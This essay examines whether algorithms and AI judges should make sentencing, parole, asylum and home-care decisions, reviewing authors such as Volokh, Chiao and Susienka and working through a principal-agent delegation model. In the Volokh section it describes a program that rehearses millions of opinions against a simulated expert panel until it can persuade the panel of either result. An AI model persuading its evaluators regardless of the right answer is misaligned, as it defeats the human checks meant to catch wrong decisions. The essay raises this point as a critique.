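
He would still have to persuade someone that the police tortured him. If the official distrusts flat voices, she can disbelieve his story as easily as she could have disbelieved his fear. A program that estimated the risk from country reports would not solve the problem either, because the estimate would depend on whether he was the kind of person the police had tortured. Kinchin and Mougouei also warned that algorithms learn from the past, although the test is about future risk. For example, a program might rate a country safe a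 month after a coup.

Feelings would also matter in deciding whether what awaits an applicant amounts to persecution, since UNHCR considers his opinions and feelings at that point. A ban on public prayer may hardly affect one man and make life unbearable for his brother. Someone applying an objective test must either ignore this difference, which would be unjust to the brother, or find out how much prayer matters to him. Hathaway and Hicks could accept such an inquiry, because they objected to making fright a condition of protection, not to considering the applicant's circumstances.

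The word "fear" has also helped applicants. In *Cardoza-Fonseca*, it was one of Justice Stevens's reasons for holding that persecution need not be probable. Officials who thought only about risk might gradually demand a better than even chance of persecution. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the law that a one-in-ten chance is enough.

### Sentencing algorithms and equal interests

The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, defends programs that predict whether prisoners will reoffend on parole. He starts from Peter Singer's principle that we should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. He imagines that a board follows an algorithm's recommendation and refuses parole to Mr Blue, who is in prison for armed robbery. Mr Blue's lawyers complain that the algorithm compared him with other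 offenders instead of assessing him individually. It is as if an air force estimated a pilot's weight from his height and muscle mass when it could have weighed him.

Bracanović answers that this would be a good objection if the court were deciding whether Mr Blue was guilty. In 2009 DNA from a glove left at a Berlin jewel robbery matched a pair of identical twins, and both went free because nobody could show which one had been there. But nobody can directly measure what someone will do after his release. An air force that wants to know whether a pilot will fall ill within ten years has to compare him with similar people, and a parole board has to do the same with a prisoner, whether or not it uses a computer. Bracanović thinks an algorithm can make the comparison more consistently than board members, who are influenced by their upbringing, moods and prejudices.

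He is convincing on prediction, but less so when he uses Singer to settle how much Mr Blue's interests count. He suggests that they may count for less once a court has fairly convicted Mr Blue of a serious crime. Singer's principle allows the public's interest in safety to outweigh Mr Blue's interest in freedom, but it doesn't allow Mr Blue's interest to count for less because of who he is.

Bracanović also borrows from R. M. Hare, who distinguished quick, intuitive moral thinking from a slower, critical kind. He considers algorithms closer to the critical kind, since fatigue and self-interest do not affect them. But Hare's critical thinker must fully represent what everyone affected wants, which a risk score does not do for anyone. It estimates only the chance of another crime, and someone must still decide how large a chance justifies keeping a man in prison. Bracanović can accept this,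 because he wants algorithms to support judges, not replace them.

Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing them. It is a conference debate speech, published under the name of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, "as told to" the media lawyer Zoe McCallum. According to a note, the views are not necessarily either author's. Anthropic sells such systems, so the own-cause rule may also bear on the speech itself.

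The speech points out that an AI judge does not get hungry or call a litigant tiresome. Its best-known evidence, which Bracanović also cites, is a 2011 study in which parole judges granted far more requests just after a meal break. Other researchers have disputed the result, as both pieces acknowledge. One criticism was that prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to come last before each break. The speech also claims that an AI judge would be more consistent, weigh credibility better and work fast enough to clear a Crown Court backlog of 80,000 cases, and that it could become more open about its real reasoning.

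The claim about speed is the strongest, since a defendant who waits four years for trial suffers whatever the verdict. The claim about credibility undermines itself. According to the speech, judging witnesses by their faces is about as reliable as reading tea leaves, but also AI is getting better at recognising faces and evaluating emotions. If a face reveals little about honesty, a better reader of faces is little improvement, and the man with the flat voice has reason to fear it. The speech adds that the machine at least "publishes its error rate". But to measure how often a program wrongly disbelieves torture victims, someone must know which applicants were telling the truth, and in asylum cases that is often impossible to find out.

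Consistency is valuable to defendants, but not if the judge consistently ignores something important. Stephen Downes (2026), replying to the speech in a comment also headed *I would rather be judged by a robot*, says that people sense countless variations between cases, even ones they cannot name, and that AI systems are still toys compared with the brain. He may be right, but if a judge cannot name what she senses, she cannot easily tell whether she is responding to a relevant difference or to a prejudice.

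Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that jurors cannot help imagining what it would be like to be the defendant, and that the possibility of hurting an innocent person makes them take their doubts seriously. Bloom would want them to imagine the victim and the defendant's next victim too. Chakravarti agrees at least about the victim, since she describes jurors as linked to the victim and to others the crime has affected.

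### Seeing what each person has to lose

Singer's example shows why impartiality needs understanding. After an earthquake, a doctor with two shots of morphine finds one victim in agony with a badly injured leg and another in mild pain. Giving them one shot each would be equal treatment, but Singer says that equal consideration of their interests requires giving both shots to the first victim, because even the second shot would relieve her pain more than it would relieve the other's. Suppose she is silent and the other victim is screaming. A doctor who goes by his own feelings may treat the wrong patient, and one who ignores suffering has no reason to prefer either. The doctor should examine both victims and ask how much pain they are in.

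Sentencing presents the same problem. Suppose a second woman carried drugs for the same dealer, but has no children and has been to prison twice before. A six-month prison sentence would be far harder on the mother than on her. Bracanović cites the American federal sentencing guidelines as an early improvement on unaided judges. For decades, under those guidelines, family ties were not ordinarily relevant to whether a judge could depart from the prescribed range. A judge who followed them would treat the two women alike, and could do so without favouring anyone or knowing that the boy existed.

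Defenders of impartiality can reply that an impartial judge need not be ignorant. He can learn about the boy from a report and give the boy's distress the same weight as any other child's, without being upset himself. This answers the charge of ignorance if the report describes this boy and not children in general, but it doesn't answer the objection that a judge who cares about nobody will stop asking for reports.

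## The argument that only results count, and a model of when to delegate

Anyone who suspects that an uncaring judge would stop asking for reports could give her some cases and see whether she does. People who take the fifth position, that only results count, would settle most disputes about judges this way.

### Volokh's persuasion test

The American law professor Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies this view to courts. He admitted that AI legal analysis was in its infancy and offered a thought experiment. He argues that if a program diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, we should use it, whether or not we would call it intelligent, and that the same is true of a program that writes good judicial opinions.

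He names his test after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who beat a steam drill in a race. In the test, a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because the court could not have filled every post with them.

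The panel members ask which opinions persuade them. Volokh prefers this to asking which are correct, because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert often finds several answers defensible. A panel member can still say whether an opinion persuaded her to accept its result, including any discretionary part such as the length of a sentence. If a program keeps persuading her that its judgments are right, Volokh does not see how she could sensibly call it a bad judge.

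He would first have such programs draft opinions for a judge to check. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, he would let the programs serve as judges, much as a law firm, after years of checking an associate's briefs, makes her a partner and stops checking them.

Volokh does not mind how the program works. His imaginary Judge Robby might produce millions of possible opinions and screen them against the precedents, which would make him similar to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster. Volokh would accept Robby if his opinions persuaded the panel, since "rule-following is as rule-following does". He adds that human judges often cannot tell why they believed a witness, and find their explanation afterwards.

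Volokh takes the objection about compassion seriously and quotes a song about it, which Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song looks at the grey-haired judges, sees that they are people like him, and thinks they should be ashamed not to understand other people. Volokh replies that we need compassionate judgments, and that a judge need not be compassionate to produce them. The panel could choose the program whose sentences its members found most compassionate.

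This reply still depends on feeling, because the panel members respond to the opinions with their own emotions. Volokh therefore still relies on people who know what it is like to miss a child, but they would approve a program once, after reading a sample of its work, and would never see the mother or hear about her son. Someone who thinks felt understanding is necessary could accept this arrangement if she thinks it is enough for the people who choose the judge to have it.

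Under the persuasion test, a panel's agreement is good evidence that an opinion is right only if the panel would be hard to persuade of something wrong. Volokh's program writes the best opinion it can for every possible result, then picks the one most likely to persuade. Suppose it becomes so skilled that it could convince the panel that the mother should go to prison and, with a different opinion, that she should go home. The panel's agreement would then be very weak evidence for either result. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to advocates, but those advocates were human and couldn't rehearse a million times against a simulated panel, as a program might.

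Volokh does ask for correctness when the dispute is about facts. The contestants would watch recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. He concedes that these cases are not entirely representative, but asks why, if the program did as well as human judges in them, we should trust it less than the judges in other cases. One reason is that the program and the judges might fail differently. Asylum seekers whose stories somebody can later prove may have had documents and good lawyers, and a program that does well with them might do badly with the man with the flat voice. An official might also do worse with him, but not necessarily to the same degree.

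He also allows exceptions. American courts would need a constitutional amendment before they could use AI judges, and a council of humans could still decide the most controversial constitutional questions. If the public refused to accept AI judges, that might be reason enough not to use them, even if the refusal was irrational.

### Comparing algorithms with actual courts

In his chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare a sentencing algorithm with the courts we have rather than with an ideal court. Critics call algorithms biased, opaque and crude, and Chiao asks whether judges are any less so. Judges often decide quickly and on little information, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Chiao also points out, as Bracanović does about parole, that bail decisions depend on predictions whether or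 not anyone uses an algorithm.

Chiao thinks the complaint about crudeness confuses simple rules with complicated ones. A mandatory minimum sentence ignores nearly everything about the defendant, but an algorithm can use hundreds or thousands of features. Nobody could recognise the Mona Lisa in a grid of sixteen pixels, but it doesn't follow that no digital image could show her.

His earlier paper, *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), argues for an algorithm that predicts what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would consider proportionate. Because it predicts judges' opinions rather than the defendant's future crimes, a country could use it without first agreeing on what punishment is for. The judge in the mother's case could learn what sentence his colleagues would probably give her, and reconsider if he had planned a far harsher one.

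In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter of the same book as Chiao's, Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022) object that we cannot call a change an improvement unless we know what our ideal is. They agree that a small improvement on existing courts is worth having. But if judges would give the mother nine months and a program would give her six, the comparison alone does not show which sentence is better. They choose legitimacy as their own standard and ask whether human or AI judges can better meet it.

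Chiao does not need a complete theory of punishment to answer them. We can know that a court is doing badly if it gives a black man a longer sentence than a white man for the same crime, even if we cannot say what either sentence should have been. Consistency looks like a standard that everyone could accept. But Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if disparity is unfair because it gives some offenders disproportionate sentences, algorithms that reduce it do not necessarily make sentencing better. Suppose six months is the right sentence for some offence, and half the judges give six while the rest give twelve. A program that gave everybody twelve would end the disparity, but it would also double the number of people who spend too long in prison.

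Even people who agree to judge by results can want different results. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model, Judge.AI, applies them and gives people advisory opinions beforehand. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, must welcome this if the model reads statutes better than judges do. If a statute does not mention children, a textualist may rate highly a program that ignores the mother's son, while Nussbaum would fail it. Posner found that a sympathetic defendant did not sway AI models, which is good news by the textualist's standard but might be bad news by Nussbaum's.

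### The economists' model

An economic theory of delegation makes the fifth position more exact. In Bengt Holmström's 1977 model, as Ball and Gao (2023) summarise it, a *principal* hands decisions to an *agent* who is better informed but wants something slightly different. She can use what he knows only if she gives him discretion, but he can use that discretion to tilt the decision towards what he wants.

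A simple version of the model needs three quantities. Suppose each case has a right answer that is a number, such as months in prison or hours of care. The right answers have variance σ² across cases, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The agent reads each case with a random error that averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to the size of the right answer. He then makes his decision by adding the same bias, b, to every reading. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the right answer, so an error of six hours is four times as bad as an error of three.

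If the principal sets a fixed rule at the mean, her average loss is σ². If she gives the agent full discretion, he misses by b plus his reading error. Squaring this gives b², the squared reading error, and a cross term that averages zero, so the average loss is b² + s². She should delegate if b² + s² is less than σ². The more the cases differ, the more useful discretion becomes, which is also the usual explanation of why legislators give judges discretion.

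Understanding lowers s². Predictive understanding is enough, and felt understanding helps only if it improves the predictions. A stake can move b in either direction. A judge who could be arrested may be less inclined to harshness than one who sees defendants as a different kind of person, but Lord Cottenham's shares gave him a reason to favour the canal company. A confidence man who telephones widows has a very small s and an enormous b. Some qualities affect both s² and b. If a former refugee decides asylum claims, her experience may help her read an applicant correctly and also incline her to say yes.

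One result of such models, which political scientists call the *ally principle*, is that a principal should choose the agent whose aims are closest to hers. In the simple version, this holds when two agents read cases equally well, because b² grows as b moves away from zero in either direction. It can fail if they differ in s, since an agent who shares the principal's aims exactly may be bad at judging what a case requires. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that it can also fail when only a limited number of situations are possible.

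The simple version treats s as fixed, so it cannot represent a judge who stops asking for reports. Ball and Gao study agents who must spend effort to learn about a case, and find that, under certain conditions, a principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. So the own-cause rule may have a drawback, if removing every bias also removes some of the agent's reason to learn about the case.

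### An invented example from home care

Suppose a council has to decide how many hours of help each old person gets at home. Australia already uses an algorithm in home care, though the figures here are invented. People need 30 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10. The council can give everyone 30 hours, let a former carer decide, or use an algorithm. The former carer remembers how tired she used to be and gives four hours too many on average. The algorithm, whose developers wanted to save money, gives three hours too few on average and assesses individual cases slightly less accurately than she does.

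| Who decides | Bias (b) | Reading error (s) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former carer | +4 | 5 | 16 + 25 = 41 |
| Algorithm | −3 | 6 | 9 + 36 = 45 |
| Former carer with a larger bias | +6 | 5 | 36 + 25 = 61 |
| Fixed rule of 30 hours | none | none | 100 |

The carer is the best choice at first because she understands the cases better, even though she has the larger bias. If her bias grows from four hours to six, the algorithm becomes the better choice. The change happens at about four and a half hours, so her initial advantage is small. The fixed rule would do better than she does only if her bias reached almost nine hours.

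The result also depends on the carer and the algorithm both acting directly on their readings. If the carer's reading is 50 hours, 20 above the mean, she has probably overestimated, because people who need that much are uncommon. Given her error rate, she would do best to move a fifth of the way back towards the mean, to 46, before adding her usual four. If both corrected their readings like this, her loss would fall to 36 and the algorithm's to about 35.5, so the algorithm would do slightly better. A gap this small is weak support for choosing either.

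A known bias is often easier to correct in a program than in a person. If the council found that the original algorithm gave three hours too few, it could add three hours to every result, and the cost would drop from 45 to 36. If the council took four hours off each of the carer's recommendations, she might notice and start recommending eight too many.

### Limited discretion

A principal can give an agent something between a fixed rule and full discretion by letting him choose from a set of permitted decisions. According to Antić and Iaryczower, when she cannot use payments to influence him and the decision is a single number, she only has to decide how much discretion to give him.

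Suppose the right answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent reads them perfectly but prefers an answer 0.2 higher. With full discretion, the average squared error is 0.2², or 0.040. With a fixed rule of 0.5, it is 0.083. If the agent may choose anything up to 0.8, he still adds 0.2 in the 60 per cent of cases where the right answer is below 0.6, and these contribute 0.024 to the average. In the rest he would prefer to go above 0.8, so he chooses 0.8. That is too high when the right answer is 0.7, exactly right at 0.8 and too low at 0.9, but never wrong by more than 0.2. These cases add only 0.005, so the total is 0.029, about a quarter less than with full discretion. No other cap would do better. A lower one would add more error where the right answers are high than it removed elsewhere.

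Sentencing ranges work in a similar way. If 0 stands for no time in prison and 1 for two years, the agent is a judge who adds nearly five months to every sentence, and the cap is a little over nineteen months. The cap lowers his sentences only for defendants who deserve more than about fourteen months. If the mother deserves no prison time, he still gives her nearly five months, which is far below the cap. A minimum sentence would restrain a lenient judge but not a harsh one. Legislators who don't know which way their judges lean may want both limits.

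A range can also allow exceptions. The notes to *Predicting Proportionality* point out that English courts must follow the sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Exceptions are useful in what psychologists call "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the prediction.

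Letting judges depart from guidelines can also let bias back in. American federal judges have not had to follow their sentencing guidelines since 2005, and Chiao cites a study by Yang that found evidence of greater racial disparities in sentences from judges appointed after that change than from those appointed earlier. The newer judges may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the added freedom caused the greater disparity, but it fits the model if some judges were biased and the guidelines had been restraining them.

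Limiting one decision-maker may also give another more power. If a rule ties the sentence to the charge, the prosecutor can influence the sentence by choosing the charge, which is one reason Chiao prefers an algorithm that only advises. The jurors who acquitted murderers to save them from an automatic death penalty similarly used the verdict to control the sentence. The model assumes that a fixed rule stays fixed, but those jurors kept the rule from being applied.

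### Where the model stops

Measuring an agent's bias requires knowing the right answer. The council might find out roughly how many hours a person needs by watching how she manages, but nobody can do this for a prison sentence. If we take the average judge's opinion as the right answer, Chiao's algorithm could have a small s and no bias. But averaging removes only the quirks that differ between judges. If all the judges are too harsh, the algorithm will be too harsh as well, and comparing it with them will not reveal this.

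Many decisions are not a choice of a single number either. The choice for the 84-year-old woman is between her own house, where she may leave the gas on again, and a care home, where she may be safe and miserable. Asylum is either granted or refused, and wrongly sending a man back to be tortured is a worse mistake than wrongly letting him stay.

Squaring the errors penalises too much and too little care equally, and people may not agree to that. In the home-care example, a missing hour may mean that an old man goes to bed at five in the afternoon because nobody can come later, while an extra hour costs the council some money. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and shortfalls count double. The carer's penalty rises from 41 to about 44, but the algorithm's rises from 45 to about 82. Even with her larger bias, the carer's penalty is about 62, so she is now the better choice in both versions.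 A treasurer with a long waiting list could reply that every unnecessary hour is taken from somebody who has none, and count the excess double instead. The model can be used to work out the consequences of either weighting, but not to decide which one is right.

It also matters whose losses these are. If the principal is a government that wants to spend less, an algorithm that gives everyone three hours too few may be its perfect ally, though the old people would call it biased. A principal can use the ally principle to find an agent who shares her goals, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks those goals are wrong.

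The model also gives no weight to who decides. If the algorithm costs 40 and the carer 41, it recommends the algorithm, even if every old person in the town would rather deal with her. One could add a penalty for decisions by machine and argue about its size. Volokh could accept this, since he already counts public hostility as a reason against AI judges. Van Wingerden and Plesničar would probably not think it enough for sentencing. In Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine*, they describe a sentence as partly a moral message, which a human judge can deliver to the offender as one moral agent to another. Someone who thinks the mother has a right to hear that message from a human judge would not want to measure the right's value in months.

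## The argument that a human decision is owed whatever the result

People who take the sixth position think a defendant has a right to be sentenced by another person, even when a program would have chosen the same sentence or a fairer one. They extend this right to some decisions outside the courts. They can accept that machine judges would be as good as Volokh hopes. They disagree about why we owe anyone a human decision, and only some of their reasons require the person deciding to feel anything.

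### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) is about people who already have duties to the person whose case they decide, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She mostly leaves out autonomous weapons and driverless cars, because a human often has no time to take control of them. A judge has time to decide a sentence, so handing that decision to a program is a choice.

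She borrows her central idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. One is esteem for a person's merits, and the other, *recognition respect*, is giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that someone is a person. The mother may have lost some people's esteem by carrying drugs, but she has as strong a claim to recognition respect as the judge.

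Susienka argues that a high-stakes decision shows this respect only if someone "bears the moral weight" of it. A human must endorse the judgement as his own, apply it to this defendant knowing what it will do to her life, and face the consequences. The decision should also affect him, since deciding another person's future "ought not leave us cold".

Suppose a program recommends a suspended sentence for the mother and a clerk reads it out. The best judges in the country would have given her the same sentence, and she goes home to her son. On this view, something has still gone wrong, because nobody decided that she should go home. The program cannot take responsibility for applying its calculation to her, and the clerk only read out the result.

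Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Legislators could close many such gaps by making the court service liable. Susienka describes a different gap, which remains even when the sentence is correct and everybody knows whose job it was to decide. She also thinks that a program would not show defendants equal respect by treating them all alike, because no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal in a temporarily vulnerable position.

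She also objects that AI reasons from data about other people, whereas she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This point is weaker, and much the same as the complaint Bracanović gave Mr Blue's lawyers. Even if programs overlook individual circumstances, better ones could take them into account, and her main argument was supposed to hold however much programs improved.

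Susienka argues that a program could not bear the weight because AI has no self-consciousness, no emotions and no body like ours, and does not take part in the "shared vulnerability" that can give rise to compassion. She thinks a judge needs these things both to make a genuine moral judgement and to communicate respect sincerely. She is relying here on claims from the second and third positions, so anyone who rejected those claims can also reject this part of her argument. But even if a machine could bear the weight, she doubts that we should give it the job, because it would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

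Susienka means a broader vulnerability than the exposure to judgement that role-reversibility requires. The official who hears the claim of the man with the flat voice will never go through her own country's asylum procedure, but somebody could hurt or humiliate her, and she could lose a child. Susienka can therefore say that asylum seekers are owed a human decision, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson found hard to say. But every human being is vulnerable in this sense, including the policemen who tortured the man, so vulnerability does little to distinguish good officials from bad ones.

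### What the person who hands over the decision loses

Susienka thinks that delegating such decisions also degrades the people who delegate them. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society when they feel shut out of running it. She fears that machines could shut people out as effectively as politicians can. A judge who spends ten years reading out a machine's recommendations may get worse at judging and come to believe that he has nothing to contribute.

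The public would also lose a way of questioning its laws. A judge who must apply a harsh statute to the woman in front of him has to consider whether the statute is right. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. The acquittals by American jurors who refused to convict under automatic death sentences support his view, because they helped to change the law. An accurate program would have convicted the guilty, and legislators would not have faced the pressure those acquittals created.

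This is a good reason to keep people involved in applying the law, but it doesn't show that the mother herself is owed a human decision. She would be entitled to feel used if she learned that a judge had decided her sentence himself to keep in practice. The damage is also gradual. A judge who delegates one sentence in a hundred will hardly lose his moral capacities, which he can still exercise in family life and in voting. Susienka accepts that the harm may be less acute in a single case, though she thinks it exists there too. Her second argument therefore supports limiting how much a society delegates better than it supports a right for each defendant.

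### Answerability

Other people want a human to decide but do not require that person to feel anything. A man whose claim has failed may want to be able to ask an official for an explanation, and may want her superiors to be able to correct or dismiss her if the explanation is bad. An official can be answerable in this way even if she has never felt pity.

But answerability does not obviously require a human to make the decision. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw, and she could answer for a program's decisions too. The man would gain little from this unless she could find out why the program refused him and could change the result. If she could do both, he would have what he asked for, but Susienka would still say that nobody had borne the weight of his case.

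She cites two earlier writers as advocates of a right to a human decision. One is the philosopher John Tasioulas, who argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022) that we can care how someone reaches a decision as well as how good the decision is. The other is the American law professor Aziz Huq, but he concluded in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) that none of the four possible justifications he examined supported a general right. These were that human decisions might be more accurate across the population, that people might have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons, that machine decisions might not be reasoned or individual enough, and that machine decisions might harm third parties. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

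Huq's doubts are strongest against the argument that a human will make a better decision or explain it more fully. Many officials explain a refusal by copying a paragraph from the previous one. Recognition respect would have to be an additional reason for requiring a human, since a program's decision could be accurate, reasoned and tailored to the individual without anyone having felt the seriousness of making it.

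### The dignity of the judge's office

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), focus more on the judge's dignity than the defendant's. They distinguish the dignity that every human being has, which nobody can reduce, from the dignity of a social role, which can rise and fall. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appellate judge walking to lunch. He insults her but doesn't lower her standing as a judge, because he doesn't know that she is one and she isn't acting as one.

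Tamez and Symons think AI could lower judges' standing. Judges earn respect partly by giving reasons, and a judge who relies on a system whose workings nobody can inspect may have no reasons of her own. She may also think less critically as she gets used to delegating work to it, or drift towards whatever legal philosophy its output reflects. Tamez and Symons want developers to build transparent systems that help judges to reason, and judges to learn how the systems work.

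Tamez and Symons consider the dignity of every human being a separate matter from the social effects of technology. They accept that we can fail to honour it, arguably even by leaving old people to robots that make them more comfortable. Susienka means much the same when she calls a machine's decision degrading, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The more important difference is who can complain. If a program makes judges less respected, the judges lose something, but the mother does so only indirectly, because she is better off in a country whose courts people trust. Tamez and Symons also allow that it may be good for some roles to lose dignity. Someone who thinks judges receive too much deference could welcome the change.

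### A decision that rests on reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that anyone who receives a legal order is entitled to one that rests on reasons of the right kind. His syntax monster could not provide such an order, because it relied on patterns in old texts when it ordered Tom to pay Chris. In his view, the relevant kinds of AI can only predict what people would consider correct. He does not claim that machines lack consciousness or deny that computers can engage in moral reasoning, and he is willing to suppose that the monster fully understands the words it prints.

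For many jobs this would not matter. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because her forecast also rests on correlations. An editor could print the monster's prediction of what a critic would write about a new novel, and the lack of reasons behind it would not make the review worse. But a judge makes a demand on Tom, and Tom can ask what justifies it.

Volokh would give Tom the persuasive opinion that came with the order, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not count that opinion as the basis of the decision. If a judge ordered Tom to pay because of the position of Saturn, then hired a brilliant lawyer to write the opinion, Tom might owe the money, but that would not be why the judge ordered him to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that in many cases there is no single right answer until a court settles the matter, so the result is right partly because the court reached it properly.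 This applies well to the mother, for whom a suspended sentence and a few months in prison might both be defensible.

One objection is that human judges run on brain cells, which have no reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that people reason at the level of conscious thought, which we cannot reduce to brain activity, while we can reduce an algorithm's workings to the electricity in its circuits. A defender of machine judges could ask that we consider machines above the level of their circuits too. Suppose a system first writes out an argument about the statute and the boy, and would have imposed a different sentence if the argument had gone differently. The argument then seems to be part of the basis for the decision, even though statistics produced every word. Researchers can test whether a system's written reasoning affects its answers in this way, and if it does, the comparison with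 the astrological judge is no longer fair.

### Lord Sumption and the jurors' doubt

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, defended human judges in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI can be invaluable for navigating the documents in a complex fraud case. But he says it cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that a judge's moral and emotional responses are an important part of judging. He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept an unwelcome decision if it seems to come from a machine.

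His first reason is that a judge without empathy would judge worse, which someone who cares only about results could test. His second reason, public confidence, would no longer apply if the public got used to machines. He comes closest to the sixth position when he calls judging "an inherently human business". Elsewhere he says that a judge's work can never be impersonal, though many who took the fourth position thought it should be.

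Chakravarti says more about what the human contributes, in discussing *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026. In the film, an AI judge gives a policeman accused of murdering his wife a guilt score of 97.5 per cent, and will have him executed unless he can lower it to 92. Chakravarti objects that a score measures only how much doubt there is, whereas jurors must consider what kind it is. For example, two juries might each be 90 per cent sure that a man is guilty. In one trial, the only witness was a long way off and there is nothing more to learn, so the jury has to decide whether the evidence is enough. In the other, the jury has not yet discussed the alibi, so it should keep talking.

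A program could make this distinction if its developers made it report what further evidence would change its estimate. But it would not be reluctant to convict, and Chakravarti thinks that reluctance is part of the job. She cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians. They were afraid to serve as jurors because they believed that judgement and punishment belonged to God. By the 1700s the courts had adopted a formula that acknowledged this hesitation.

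Reluctance makes jurors careful, which anyone can recognise as a benefit. But Chakravarti also sees a verdict as a sign that the jurors are willing to be accountable for the punishment, and no gain in accuracy could replace that. Whitman, however, suggests that unanimity historically gave jurors "moral comfort" because it spread the responsibility among twelve people. Susienka warns that nobody receives recognition respect when responsibility is spread so widely that no one admits to having it. By making conviction bearable for jurors, unanimity may be a first step in that direction, though American courts can ask each juror to confirm the verdict aloud.

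### Does anyone have a right to a worse decision?

Suppose that a suspended sentence is right for the mother and that the program would have given her one. The judge, who has had a bad week, sends her to prison for four months, and her son goes to live with strangers. The judge feels the weight of the decision and loses sleep over it. Even if his decision gave her the respect she was owed, she might have preferred to go without that respect and receive the right sentence.

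The law sometimes accepts worse results for the sake of proper procedure. An appeal court may quash a guilty man's conviction because the police refused to let him see a lawyer. But in that case the defendant benefits and the harm falls on the public. If human judges are worse than a program, the harm falls partly on the defendants whom the human decision was meant to respect. A closer comparison is a patient's right to refuse a life-saving operation. That right can also harm the person who holds it, but she decides whether to use it.

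Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, and she mentions people whose country has a history of applying the law unfairly to them. This answers the mother's complaint, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If delegation also degrades the judge and weakens everybody's sense of responsibility, the mother cannot consent on their behalf, and her son has not agreed to anything either. Defendants would also pick whichever judge they expected to be more lenient, and a man who arrived in the country last week could hardly make an informed choice.

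She also concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and wants the public to deliberate about where to draw the line. On this reading, something is lost whenever a machine decides, but we do not always have to prevent the loss. This view is easier to defend than an absolute right to a human decision, and it makes the choice depend partly on how much the results differ. Suppose that human officials wrongly refuse fifteen out of every hundred genuine refugees and a program wrongly refuses ten. Insisting on human officials would send five more people in every hundred back to danger, and it is hard to see how respect for them could require that. If the difference were one in ten thousand, a country might reasonably keep its officials.

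Ebrahimi Afrouzi questions whether we face this choice. He argues that courts are slow and inconsistent largely because governments underfund them, and that governments could spend more without giving up any ideal. Susienka worries that a court that turns to AI will have less reason to hire and train people. Both are right that the comparison should include better human courts. But a defendant whose trial is four years away will be tried by the courts as they are, and more money would not prevent every human error. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the hard question is how much we are willing to give up for decisions that rest on reasons.

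An indifferent official poses a different kind of problem. If she refuses forty claims in a month and feels nothing, she can still be answerable. She can also satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, since she applies a rule and can cite it. But she does not bear the moral weight of her decisions, and Susienka would have to say that she fails the applicants much as a machine would. On that view, applicants are owed a decision by somebody who takes it seriously, but a right to a human decision guarantees only that it is made by somebody capable of taking it seriously.

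A court can require an official to read the file and give reasons, but it cannot check whether the case weighed on her. She could still have a duty to let it weigh on her, just as parents owe their children love even though no court can order them to feel it. But if a state knows that its officials are exhausted and have stopped caring, it cannot claim to respect applicants merely because a human being signs each refusal. To respect them, it would have to give the officials fewer cases.

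### What people say they want

Psychologists have roughly tested Lord Sumption's prediction, mostly by asking members of the public about imaginary cases. In "People are averse to machines making moral decisions", Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, and this dislike was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise in reducing the dislike, but it was hard to eliminate.

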